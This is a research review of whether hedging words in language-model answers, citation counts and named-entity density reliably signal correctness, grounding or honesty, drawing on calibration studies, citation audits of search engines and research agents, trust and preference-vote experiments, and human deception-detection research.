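A model might use "probably" differently from people and still be easy to interpret if it used the word consistently. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this by calculating how often a model is right when it uses each phrase. On one set of questions, for example, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers and was right in 20, an accuracy of 64.5%. They tested seven models on seven datasets, ranging from school mathematics to case law.

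They then used the figures from one part of a dataset to predict accuracy on the rest. The average calibration error was 8.2 points, but it rose to 17.7 points when they applied the figures to a different dataset. That was slightly worse than the 16.6 points for percentages that the models stated themselves. Someone who had tested a model on very similar questions could therefore estimate how often its "fairly certain" answers were correct, but the estimate would be unreliable for other questions.

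Even within a dataset, good predictions do not by themselves show that a model's hedges help find errors. If a model got 70% of a dataset right and used "probably" and "certainly" at random, it would be right about 70% of the time with either word in both parts of the dataset. The predictions would be almost perfect, but neither word would help anyone find an error. Real models were not that bad, but the phrases they used had similar accuracies, with a standard deviation of only about a fifth of the mean in a typical dataset.

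Answers containing a given phrase, such as "probably", also tended to be correct more often on datasets the model found easier. The average correlation between a phrase's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy on each dataset was 0.76. Liu and colleagues also ranked the phrases by accuracy on each dataset, and the order changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026), Liu and Cohan repeated the exercise with intrinsic confidence in place of accuracy. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions from 11 datasets and to hedge when uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence. They estimated each model's confidence in its sentences by sampling more answers, then averaged it over the sentences that contained each hedge. On the same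 dataset, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets the error was 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

The order of the phrases looked much steadier here, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as another phrase. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, whether a sentence had a hedge meant roughly the same thing everywhere, but which hedge it had did not.

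This is one reason to prefer simple counts. A lexicon that grades hedges by strength may describe readers' impressions better, but no fixed set of strengths would fit a model's confidence on every dataset.

Liu and Cohan also tried a "metacognitive" prompt that told four models they had good access to their own uncertainty. Earlier research had found that this prompt brings a model's wording, as people would read it, closer to the model's confidence. But it did not help the models use different phrases for different levels of confidence. The spread of confidence between phrases, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Predictions within a dataset also became slightly less accurate for all four models.

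### When another model reads the answer

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that a model's wording is informative about whether its answer is right, in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They gave 80 models a hard multiple-choice test and asked each for a short explanation, an answer, a percentage for its confidence, and hedges if it was uncertain. They then removed the percentage and had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate how certain the answer sounded from 0 to 1.

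On average, this rating separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated percentages did, and better than the probabilities of the tokens (the words and pieces of words that the model had produced). It was also better calibrated than either, and the margin was about 10% on both measures. The averages hide large differences between models, as these AUROCs show:

| Model | Judged wording | Stated percentage | Token probabilities |
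|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.754 | 0.513 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.570 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.705 | 0.689 | 0.688 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.684 |
| Grok 3 | 0.774 | 0.790 | 0.703 |

The wording had its biggest lead in the smallest models, for a reason Tao and colleagues found to be largely unrelated to hedging. Small models often failed to follow the instructions, and the judge tended to rate such answers as uncertain. Many of these answers were also wrong, so the judge's ratings matched the errors even though they reflected the badly formed replies. In GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, asking for a percentage worked as well as the wording or slightly better.

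The judge could also see the question and the explanation. It was told to rate only how certain the answer sounded, but a mistake in the reasoning might have lowered its rating anyway. The judge ranked hedges sensibly when the researchers tested it on sentences like the earlier one about Maria's boss, but those sentences contained no mistakes, so the test does not rule out this problem on real answers.

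How hedges compare with token probabilities depends on which tokens the researchers use. Tao and colleagues averaged over the whole response, so their figure partly reflects how predictable the explanation's phrasing was. Terranova and colleagues used only the probabilities of the answer letters, in 23 open models, and got the opposite result. The letter probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedges and stated percentages. When they removed the answer options, they had to average over the words of the answer instead. Hedges then did better, but both measures were poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.490 for hedges and 0.537 for token probabilities.

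For Qwen3-32B, checking the answer against ten more samples identified errors better than the judged wording did, with an AUROC of 0.817 compared with 0.705, and had less than half the calibration error. However, it requires generating ten extra answers to every question. Wording may still improve error detection when combined with repeated sampling. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) combined a measure of how uncertain an answer sounds with a measure of how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. The combination detected false answers better than the second measure alone in every model tested. But the study estimated both measures from the model's internal activity, so it did not test a word count.

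### Would a plain word count do as well?

Tao and colleagues did not try counting hedges. Their AUROCs of 0.7 or more can't fairly be compared with the 0.56 in *Wrong with Confidence*, because the studies used different questions and models, and only one asked for hedges. But a count gives every unhedged answer the same score. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers. Even if they had hedged none of their right answers, the AUROC would have been only 0.62. A judge can rank two unhedged answers by other signs, such as whether a reply offers two alternatives.

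Hedge counts may predict errors better in the reasoning that many models write before they answer, since that reasoning is longer than the answer and has more room for expressions of doubt. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), models explained how they had classified pieces of classroom conversation. Explanations of wrong classifications tended to contain more tentative words, such as "might" and "could".

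According to *SELFDOUBT* (2026), models express doubt in different words, so a fixed list can miss much of it. The method first asks several models for words that suggest uncertainty and words that suggest checking an answer, and keeps those that most of them agree on. It then expands both lists separately for each model, using reasoning not labeled as right or wrong, and compares how often the two kinds of words occur.

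*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) trains a small language model to turn a hedged sentence into a confidence score. This is a compromise between using a list of hedges and using a large model as a judge. The small model takes much less compute to run than a large judge and can respond to phrases that no list contains.

### Hesitation as a habit

Some expressions of doubt may be mostly a habit of style. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four language models. It separates "genuine" markers of uncertainty, such as "might" or a phrase that points to evidence, from "performed" ones, which sound thoughtful but don't tie the doubt to anything specific. Performed markers appeared 0.114 times per sentence in the models' essays, about twice the rate in either human group (0.057 and 0.058). The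 models also ended 24.0% of their essays without settling the question, often with a phrase like "remains an open question", compared with 2.7% for the experts.

An ordinary hedge list would probably miss this difference, since Bakhshi classes most of its words as genuine. The models used genuine markers 0.242 times per sentence, between the rates for experts (0.283) and other people (0.182).

There is weaker evidence that the extra hesitation is empty. A language model did the labeling, and nobody checked its labels against those of human coders. The prompt told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", an instruction the human writers never had. Bakhshi thinks this reduced the performed hesitation, but it could just as easily have increased it. The study did not measure the models' confidence or check their claims, so "performed" describes the form of the words, not what the model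 would have answered if asked again.

Phrases that are only a mannerism can still warn of errors. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* found that phrases such as "I think" and "I realize" were much more common in explanations of wrong classifications. The paper dismisses them as "performative reasoning", filler that a model produces when it has no clear argument. But if the filler appears mostly in those cases, counting it helps to find the errors.

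The word "wait" is harder to use as a sign that a model is changing its mind, because models often write it both before and after they settle on an answer, and a count doesn't separate the two. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in each piece of reasoning after which the answer no longer changed, and found that "wait" and "but" were among the most common sentence-opening markers both before and after it. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found the same two uses by tracking the probability of the answer. Before the probability jumped, "wait" usually introduced another possibility or extended the reasoning, and afterwards the model was mostly double-checking or restating a solution it had already reached.

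## Does the number of citations show that an answer is grounded?

The number of citations in an answer is a poor guide to how much of the answer they support. A count of zero is informative, because the reader then has no sources to check. When systems do cite sources, audits of search engines and research agents have found no consistent relation between how much a system cites and how often its sources support what it says. Readers still tend to trust an answer more when it has a citation. Users of one search platform favored answers with irrelevant citations about as much as answers with supporting ones, though researchers voting on answers about science were more discerning.

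### Counting citations and checking them

Citation density is the number of citations divided by the length of the text, in words or sentences. Neither the count nor the density requires reading the sources, but citation recall and citation precision do. Recall is the share of an answer's claims that its citations support, and precision is the share of its citations that support the claim they follow.

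Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, set out rules for measuring citation recall and precision. They treat each sentence as one claim and expect a source for nearly every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic". A sentence counts toward recall if its citations together support all of it. A citation counts toward precision if it supports the whole sentence by itself. A citation that supports only part of the sentence also counts if the citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Without this exception, combining two sources in one sentence would lower a writer's precision score.

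Here are two invented answers about the Orrvik bridge. They contain the same four sentences but cite different sources.

| Sentence | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | 3 citations: one supports it, two never mention the bridge | 1 citation, which supports it |
| Marta Lind, who trained in Copenhagen, designed it. | 2 citations, neither of which mentions Lind | 2 citations: one names the designer, the other covers her training |
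| It cost more than planned. | 2 citations: one gives the cost but not the plan, one is irrelevant | none |
| Sixty workers lost their jobs. | 1 citation, about another bridge | none |
| **Citation count** | 8 | 3 |
| **Citations per sentence** | 2 | 0.75 |
| **Citation recall** | 1/4 = 25% | 2/4 = 50% |
| **Citation precision** | 1/8 = 12.5% | 3/3 = 100% |

Answer A has more than twice as many citations as B, but B has higher recall and precision. If B's writer added an irrelevant reference beside each of the three good ones, B would have 6 citations, but its recall would stay at 50% and its precision would fall to 50%. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall and very low precision. They therefore also combine the two measures in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 17% for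 A and 67% for B.

The number of citations sets an upper limit on recall. If each citation belongs to one sentence, an answer with 20 sentences and three citations can have at most three supported sentences, or 15%. Recall could still be zero, since all three citations could be irrelevant.

### Do systems that cite more have better support?

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write their own answers, and 34 annotators checked the citations. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The annotators also rated how useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 5.

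| Search engine | Recall | Precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat's recall could not be high because it often gave no citation at all. The engines with more precise citations also seemed less useful, though this correlation of −0.96 comes from only four averages. A plausible reason is that staying close to a source's wording makes a sentence easy to support but not necessarily relevant. Bing Chat stayed the closest, and when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, a question from an Oxford college's entrance exam, it copied statements about biological evolution from its sources.

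Those engines are long out of date, and more recent audits show that the number of citations depends heavily on the product. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put the same 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to four search engines. One cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer, and the other three cited between 7.3 and 8.4. Because the queries were identical, the gap comes from how the engines work, and it does not show that the first engine's answers were twice as well supported.

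In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports, then tested whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it backed up the facts in the text. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, so someone who clicked a link and skimmed the page would usually find nothing wrong. But the share of citations that passed the fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

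Onweller and colleagues conclude that citing more is associated with lower accuracy. OpenAI's models cited the most and averaged 50% on the fact check, compared with 62% for Anthropic's. However, Google's two models cited less than OpenAI's and averaged 47%. A comparison of three companies with one exception is weak evidence for a trade-off, but it gives no reason to think that more citations mean better support.

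The same researchers also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score on the fact check fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 searches. The experiment shows that a longer search, which might look more thorough, can produce an answer with worse support. It can't show the effect of an extra citation, because the researchers varied the amount of searching and not the number of citations.

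The pass rates may be too low, because an LLM judged the citations and failed uncertain cases. The program also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it. A citation that applied only to the last sentence could then fail for not supporting the others.

*MagTrace* (2026), a test about magnetic materials, gives another case where the number of citations is a poor guide to their quality. It scored citations on whether the paper existed, was eligible and supported the claim. Answers written from memory scored 0.425, answers written after one search scored 0.812, and those of a full research agent scored 0.867. Among citations with an abstract that the judge could read, the model working from memory produced 122, the single search 1,274 and the agent 550. The agent therefore scored slightly higher than the single search with fewer than half as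 many readable citations, and the score depended far more on whether the system had searched than on how much it cited.

Other audits report a wide range of support rates. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports citation accuracy between 40% and 80% in search engines and deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Some agents cited very thoroughly but still made many unsupported statements. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives figures from earlier benchmarks. On one, OpenAI Deep Research scored 78% and Claude with search scored 94%. On another, citation quality was at most 65%. According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), Xu and colleagues judged only about 11% of 98,020 claims to be insufficiently supported. These figures can't be used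 to rank the systems because some audits score claims, others score citations, and each has its own standard for support.

A claim can also lack a good citation even though the system found a source for it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors through three open-source research systems. In these systems, several AI agents search and take notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report from the notes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of those were hallucinations, claims that the orchestrator's notes did not fully support. In the rest, the claim was in the notes, but the orchestrator had dropped a citation, given too few, or relied on a note that had none. Citation recall counts all of these as failures, so it can understate how much of a report came from real sources. The errors were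 labelled automatically, and the labels matched human ones exactly for 76% of 50 test sentences, so the split is approximate.

### What a citation does to a reader's trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a randomized experiment with 303 people. Each person asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw relevant links, and others saw links taken at random from other people's questions. The relevant links were the top Google results for an answer the model had already written, so even they played no part in producing it.

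Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was statistically significant but small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The increase from one to five was not significant. Ding and colleagues analyzed about 3,000 ratings as if each came from a different person, although each person gave ten, so the evidence for the first increase is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.001 suggests.

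In a regression that controlled for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations and by 0.27 points over random ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points over none. The paper describes this as a gain in trust even from random citations, but the published regression does not test whether a difference this small could be due to chance.

People rarely checked the sources. They moved the mouse over a citation number to see the link's address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. Even this is a generous measure of checking, since it doesn't require opening the page. People had less trust in the answers they checked, but they may have checked them because they already had doubts.

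### How people vote on answers with citations

Larger studies use votes instead of trust ratings. On the public website Search Arena, users asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analyzed about 12,000 votes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, built a similar site for questions about scientific literature and collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers.

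Both used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the chance that one answer beats another. With an added feature such as citation count,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γx)),

where a and b are the overall strengths of the two models that wrote the answers, x is the normalized difference in the feature, and γ is its coefficient. For equally strong models and x = 1, a coefficient of 0.209 gives A a 55% chance of winning, and one of 0.039 gives it a 51% chance.

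| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length of answer | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The Search Arena figures for supporting and irrelevant citations come from a smaller sample of about 800 conversations, in which a language model compared each claim with the page it cited. Users favored supporting and irrelevant citations almost equally, and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. In SciArena, by contrast, supporting citations helped an answer about as much as bad ones hurt it.

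Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and found that researchers preferred answers with fewer citations. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in citation count lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in the difference in source diversity raised it by 1.8 points.

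The analysis measures diversity by entropy, −Σp log₂p, where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to each source. Eight citations to a single paper have a diversity of 0, while eight or sixteen spread evenly over four papers have a diversity of 2. The analysis holds diversity constant when it estimates the effect of the citation count, so it partly measures what happens when an answer cites the same papers more often. An extra citation to a new paper would usually raise both the count and the diversity, and their effects would partly cancel.

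Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a second dataset with only 169 usable comparisons. More citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 6.5 points, though the interval ran from almost zero to 12.9. More diversity raised it by 11.7 points. People also penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points.

### How language models judge the same answers

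Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the comparisons. Three were general models, and the fourth, Skywork, was trained specifically to judge answers. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning on SciArena changed when each feature increased by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Judge | More citations | More diverse sources | Longer answer |
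|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | −3.5* | +1.8* | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.1* | +7.5* | +10.1* |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.4 | +5.2* | +11.1* |
| Qwen3 30B | −0.4 | +6.2* | +9.4* |
| Skywork | −12.8* | +7.0* | 0.0 |

All four judges favored diverse sources more strongly than the researchers did, but they differed on the number of citations. Skywork penalized high counts more than three times as heavily as people did, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference. A developer who used one of these models to choose between answers would therefore get a bias that depends on the model. On ResearchQA, neither the number of citations nor mismatches with the reference list had a significant effect on any of the four judges.

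The judges could not open the sources, and a further test suggests that they relied on how the references looked. The researchers altered one answer's reference list in each ResearchQA pair and left its text unchanged. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the years made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose that answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title led to the wrong page, reduced their preference by only 2 to 4 points, though it would have caused the most trouble for a reader trying to check a claim. Wrong years in the past also reduced it more than years in the future, even though future years are obviously impossible.

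### Why the voting studies disagree

The studies of human votes differ in who voted and how the votes were analyzed. SciArena helps to separate these differences because Zhao and colleagues analyzed its votes with the same kind of model as Search Arena, and Hou and colleagues later analyzed SciArena votes with more controls. The coefficient falls from 0.209 in Search Arena to 0.039 in Zhao and colleagues' analysis, so much of the gap existed before anyone controlled for diversity. In Hou and colleagues' analysis, the slight preference for more citations becomes a preference for fewer.

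Expertise probably contributed to the first change. SciArena's initial voters had each written at least two peer-reviewed papers, and they were better than Search Arena's users at telling good citations from bad ones. But SciArena also gave both models the same retrieved passages and removed most formatting, and its users asked about research instead of shopping, news or software. Any of these differences could have made the number of citations less important.

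Access to the sources is a weaker explanation. The researchers could look up the papers, but Search Arena's answers also contained links. Whether people used those links may matter, and the experiment on trust suggests that members of the public rarely do. Lack of access doesn't always lead to a preference for more citations either, since none of the four LLM judges showed a significant preference for them on either dataset.

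The second change, from slightly positive to negative, comes at least partly from the controls. Besides diversity, Hou and colleagues controlled for length and for the amount of content in each answer that was missing from the other. Researchers liked this unique content, and an answer with more content usually needs more citations. Without that control, the estimated effect of citation count includes some of the effect of the content. The same problem could affect Search Arena, where users strongly preferred longer answers and Miroyan and colleagues report the effects of length and citation count separately.

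Hou and colleagues also excluded ties and any pair in which an answer had no citations. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover the change from no citations to one, the only increase that significantly raised trust in the randomized experiment. If Search Arena's votes include answers without citations, part of its positive coefficient could come from people preferring some citations to none, rather than ten to five.

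All of the voting studies are correlational. Their statistical models account for some systems being better than others overall, but the same system can answer one question well and the next badly. If it finds more sources for questions it understands better, people may prefer those answers for reasons unrelated to their citations. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the number of citations at random. But their answers were three sentences long, with the citations added afterward, so readers of a long report might respond differently to additional sources.

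## Do names, dates and places mark an honest account?

Names, dates and places are at best a weak sign that someone is telling the truth. Truthful hotel reviews contained more of them than fake ones, but people who lied about their weekend plans named more people and places than people who told the truth. In arguments about general facts, there was no reliable difference. The theories that predict more detail in honest accounts are about people, who have memories to draw on and reasons to fear being caught, so these theories probably don't apply to language models.

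### Measuring specific detail

Named-entity density is the share of a text's words that name specific people, places, organizations, dates or quantities. Marek, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Text Summarization of Czech News Articles Using Named Entities*, used it to pick out informative sentences, not to detect lies. Their formula is

density = E / N,

where N is the number of words in the sentence and E is the number of those words that belong to a named entity. Some researchers who study lying instead count each entity once, however many words it has and however often it appears, and divide that number by N. Here are two invented accounts of an evening out, each 20 words long:

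> A. I met a friend after work. We ate at a small restaurant, saw a film and took the bus home.
>
> B. I met Ingrid Dahl on Friday. We ate at Café Nord, saw Vertigo and took the 22:40 bus to Orrvik.

| Account | Named entities | Entity words ÷ all words | Different entities ÷ all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 ÷ 20 = 0% | 0 ÷ 20 = 0% |
| B | Ingrid Dahl, Friday, Café Nord, Vertigo, 22:40, Orrvik | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% |

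Programs that find named entities usually estimate from the context whether a word is a name, instead of looking it up in a list. This lets them recognize unfamiliar names, but they also make mistakes. The program that Marek and colleagues trained for Czech had an F-score of 78.45, and the best one at the time scored 86.39. These programs also count some phrases that are not very specific. The widely used program spaCy, for example, counts "2 nights" as a date.

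A text's subject can affect its density of names, dates and places more than its honesty does. In Marek and colleagues' main collection of Czech news, about 36% of headlines contained no named entity, compared with 14% in a group of articles that seemed to be about concerts and festivals. Music reporters have more performers and venues to name, and are presumably no more honest than their colleagues.

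### Why liars might leave details out

Reality monitoring, a theory of memory, gives one reason to expect more detail in honest accounts. People form memories of real events through their senses, so these memories should contain more sights, sounds, places and times than memories of imagined events. A liar has to make up the details that an honest person can remember.

Another reason is that details can expose a lie. A liar needs details to sound convincing but wants to avoid any that an investigator could check, which *Using the verifiability of details as a test of deception* (Kleinberg, Nahari and Verschuere, 2016) describes as the liar's dilemma. The safest choice is to give many details that nobody can check, so the verifiability approach counts only checkable ones. A detail qualifies if it describes an activity that the speaker did with an identifiable person, that an identifiable person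 witnessed, or that technology may have recorded.

In the first test of this approach, participants spent 30 minutes on ordinary activities, such as drinking coffee or visiting a bookshop. Some then described what they had done, and others wrote an entirely false account. Counting checkable details separated true from false accounts with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for counting all details.

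Trained coders had to find and classify every detail by hand, which is too slow for large collections of text. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore proposed counting named entities instead. "I saw Dan in the Starbucks" has two, which give an investigator a person and a place to check, while "I saw a guy in a cafe" has none. But this method misses some of the best evidence. In one of their examples, a woman says that she and her husband saw their neighbour's daughter kissing her boyfriend on the doorstep. An investigator could question at least three witnesses, but the sentence would have a named-entity density of zero because it names nobody.

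The verifiability approach also applies only to events that someone could check, so it is of little use for opinions. It works less well when a lie is part of a story that is hard to check. In a study of insurance claims, it classified only 57.5% of statements correctly when claimants were asked for as much detail as possible. When the researchers told claimants that they would treat checkable details as a sign of honesty, accuracy rose to 77.5%. The instruction probably helps because honest claimants can remember more checkable details, while liars have few to add.

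### Hotel reviews and other kinds of text

The best evidence for named-entity density comes from hotel reviews. *Using Named Entities for Computer-Automated Verbal Deception Detection* (2018) found that the proportion of named entities separated truthful reviews from fake ones better than chance, and better than either a LIWC word count or speciteller, a program that scores how specific a sentence is.

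The measure did moderately better than chance. *When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025) reports a "discriminative power" of 0.67 for positive reviews and 0.65 for negative ones. The paper doesn't name the statistic, but it is probably AUROC, which would mean that a random truthful review has a higher density than a random fake one about two times in three. That is useful because people find the task hard. Three students who judged 160 reviews from the same collection were right only 57.3% of the time on average.

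However, the truthful reviews were posts on travel websites, while the fake ones were written by paid online workers who had 30 minutes and a link to the hotel's website. A difference in density could therefore reflect who wrote the reviews, how much they cared or whether they knew Chicago, where the hotels were. Someone honestly summarizing the hotel's website might also mention few nearby streets.

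In *Using linguistically-defined specific details to detect deception across domains*, Vogler and Pearl tested whether specific details are as useful for detecting deception in other kinds of text. They compared the hotel reviews with essays about abortion, the death penalty and best friends, and with answers to interview questions. Their measures included proper nouns, exact numbers, and phrases that make a noun more precise, such as "calm, restorative" in "a calm, restorative oasis".

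Proper nouns were at least twice as common in the hotel reviews as in the essays or interviews. But within each kind of text, their frequency did not differ significantly between true and false examples. Exact numbers were significantly more common in truthful reviews and essays than in false ones, but not in truthful interviews. Since named entities include numbers, some of the earlier success with hotel reviews may have come from numbers instead of names.

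Vogler and Pearl then trained a program on two kinds of text, using only their measures of detail, and tested it on the third. The accuracy column is the average of the other two columns because each test had equal numbers of true and false texts.

| Tested on | Lies identified | Truthful texts identified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 81% | 22% | 51.5% |
| Hotel reviews | 49% | 61% | 55% |
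| Essays | 82% | 27% | 54.5% |

Vogler and Pearl argue that these measures could be useful when missing a lie is worse than making a false accusation. But in two of the three tests, the program found most of the lies mainly because it labeled most texts as lies. Suppose 50 of 1,000 essays are deceptive. At the rates above, the program would flag 41 of them, along with about 690 honest essays. Only about 6% of the flagged essays would be deceptive, barely more than the 5% among all the essays.

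Details can even be more common in lies. Vogler and Pearl describe an earlier study of company conference calls about financial reports that found deceptive statements were more specific than truthful ones. That study measured specificity by counting time and place words, numbers and several kinds of grammatical words, so its measure was broader than a count of names.

### When liars name more people and places

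Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018), in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, asked 292 people to write about something they had done last weekend or planned to do next weekend. Some described a real activity, and others had to pretend an assigned activity was real. All of them knew they could earn a bonus if experts believed them.

In statements about next weekend's plans, the density of different entities was 3.90% when the statements were true and 3.85% when they were false. The overall difference was not significant. Liars named more people and places, while truth-tellers gave more dates and times, so the differences partly canceled out. When describing next weekend, liars named people 0.73 times per 100 words, compared with 0.34 for truth-tellers.

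The instructions could have caused some of this, because the liars' assigned activities contained extra details, such as "with a friend" or "to Spain". Kleinberg and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 385 people and gave liars and truth-tellers equally general instructions. They registered their predictions in advance. Liars again named more people and places, but the effects were small (Cohen's f of 0.11 and 0.12, where 0.10 is small and 0.25 moderate). The differences in dates and times disappeared.

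This is the opposite of what the verifiability approach predicts for names, though it may fit the approach's reasoning. Nobody can easily check an online stranger's plans for next Saturday, so naming a friend carries little risk. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest that liars may prepare too much, while truth-tellers assume their honesty will be obvious. In the second experiment, liars spent an average of 3.17 seconds on each word and truth-tellers 2.52. That fits the idea of extra preparation, but it could also mean that inventing a plan is harder.

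The study also shows how easily lie detectors can look more accurate than they are. A program using LIWC categories correctly classified 81% of a small test set of next-weekend statements from the first experiment, but only 63% of statements that people wrote under similar conditions in the second. The second result is still better than guessing, but most research on automatic lie detection doesn't include a test on a new group of people.

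### Lies that are not about events

People can also lie by arguing for something they don't believe. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, built three collections of such arguments, two in German and one in English. For the first, they asked people to argue for claims such as "eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion" and then to say whether they believed them. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer didn't believe the claim, whether or not the claim was true.

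Arguing for a claim can make people start to believe it, which would put some texts in the wrong group. For the other two collections, participants first picked a statement they strongly believed and explained why. After being told that their texts would appear in a public forum, they wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite. The three collections contain 2,803 texts in total.

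Velutharambath and colleagues tested language features including named entities, pronouns, emotional words and sentence length. None had a significant correlation with honesty in any of the three collections. They also tested four older collections of English texts, where some correlations were significant but were not always in the same direction. The table shows three of the older collections and the new English one. A positive number means that a feature was more common in honest texts, and an asterisk marks a significant correlation.

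| Feature | Opinions on moral issues | Single-sentence claims | Personal plans | New English arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named people | −0.08* | 0.02 | 0.13* | −0.03 |
| Proper nouns | −0.15* | 0.04* | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Certainty words | 0.05 | −0.04* | 0.10* | −0.06 |
| References to oneself | 0.15* | −0.04 | 0.09* | −0.03 |

Honest writers named fewer people than liars when giving opinions but more when describing plans. In the weekend study, however, where people also described plans, liars named more people, so the subject alone doesn't determine the direction. All of these correlations are weak. The largest for named people, 0.13, accounts for less than 2% of the variation (0.13² ≈ 0.017).

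The new arguments, such as the one that camels store water in their humps, don't describe remembered events, so neither reality monitoring nor the verifiability approach gives a clear reason to expect more names from honest writers. The results therefore don't refute either theory for alibis or insurance claims, but they do show that named-entity density is not a general measure of honesty. Much of what people ask language models to write is more like these arguments than like an alibi.

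More complex methods did not solve the problem. Velutharambath and colleagues trained a language model to detect deception. Its F1 score was near 0.8 on the moral opinions but close to 0.5 on the new arguments, about the same as guessing. They suspect that the model had learned the peculiarities of the older collection instead of general signs of lying.

### When most of a lie is true

Many experiments compare a true story with one that is false throughout, but people often lie by changing parts of a true story. Loconte and Kleinberg asked 1,042 people to write about something that had happened to them, such as a car accident, a job interview or a breakup. Each person wrote a true account and a deceptive one of the same event, in random order. The deceptive account had a purpose, such as getting more money for the accident. Participants then marked the lies in it.

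On average, only 32% of the words in a deceptive account belonged to a lie. In one example, the writer's mother, the dog, the stop sign and the other driver appear in both the true and the false version, but in the false one the mother's leg is badly hurt. The lie is about what happened to real people and places that an investigator could check.

Loconte and Kleinberg counted the named people, times, places and quantities in honest and deceptive accounts, and found no significant overall difference in any of the counts. Their best language model classified 64% of the accounts correctly. Another model, which had been 79% accurate in earlier research on fabricated statements, classified only 56% correctly. It correctly identified 76% of the truthful accounts but only 35% of the deceptive ones.

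The deceptive accounts also had more words, perhaps because many of the instructions invited people to exaggerate. If a liar added an injury but left the names unchanged, the density of names would fall slightly only because the account was longer.

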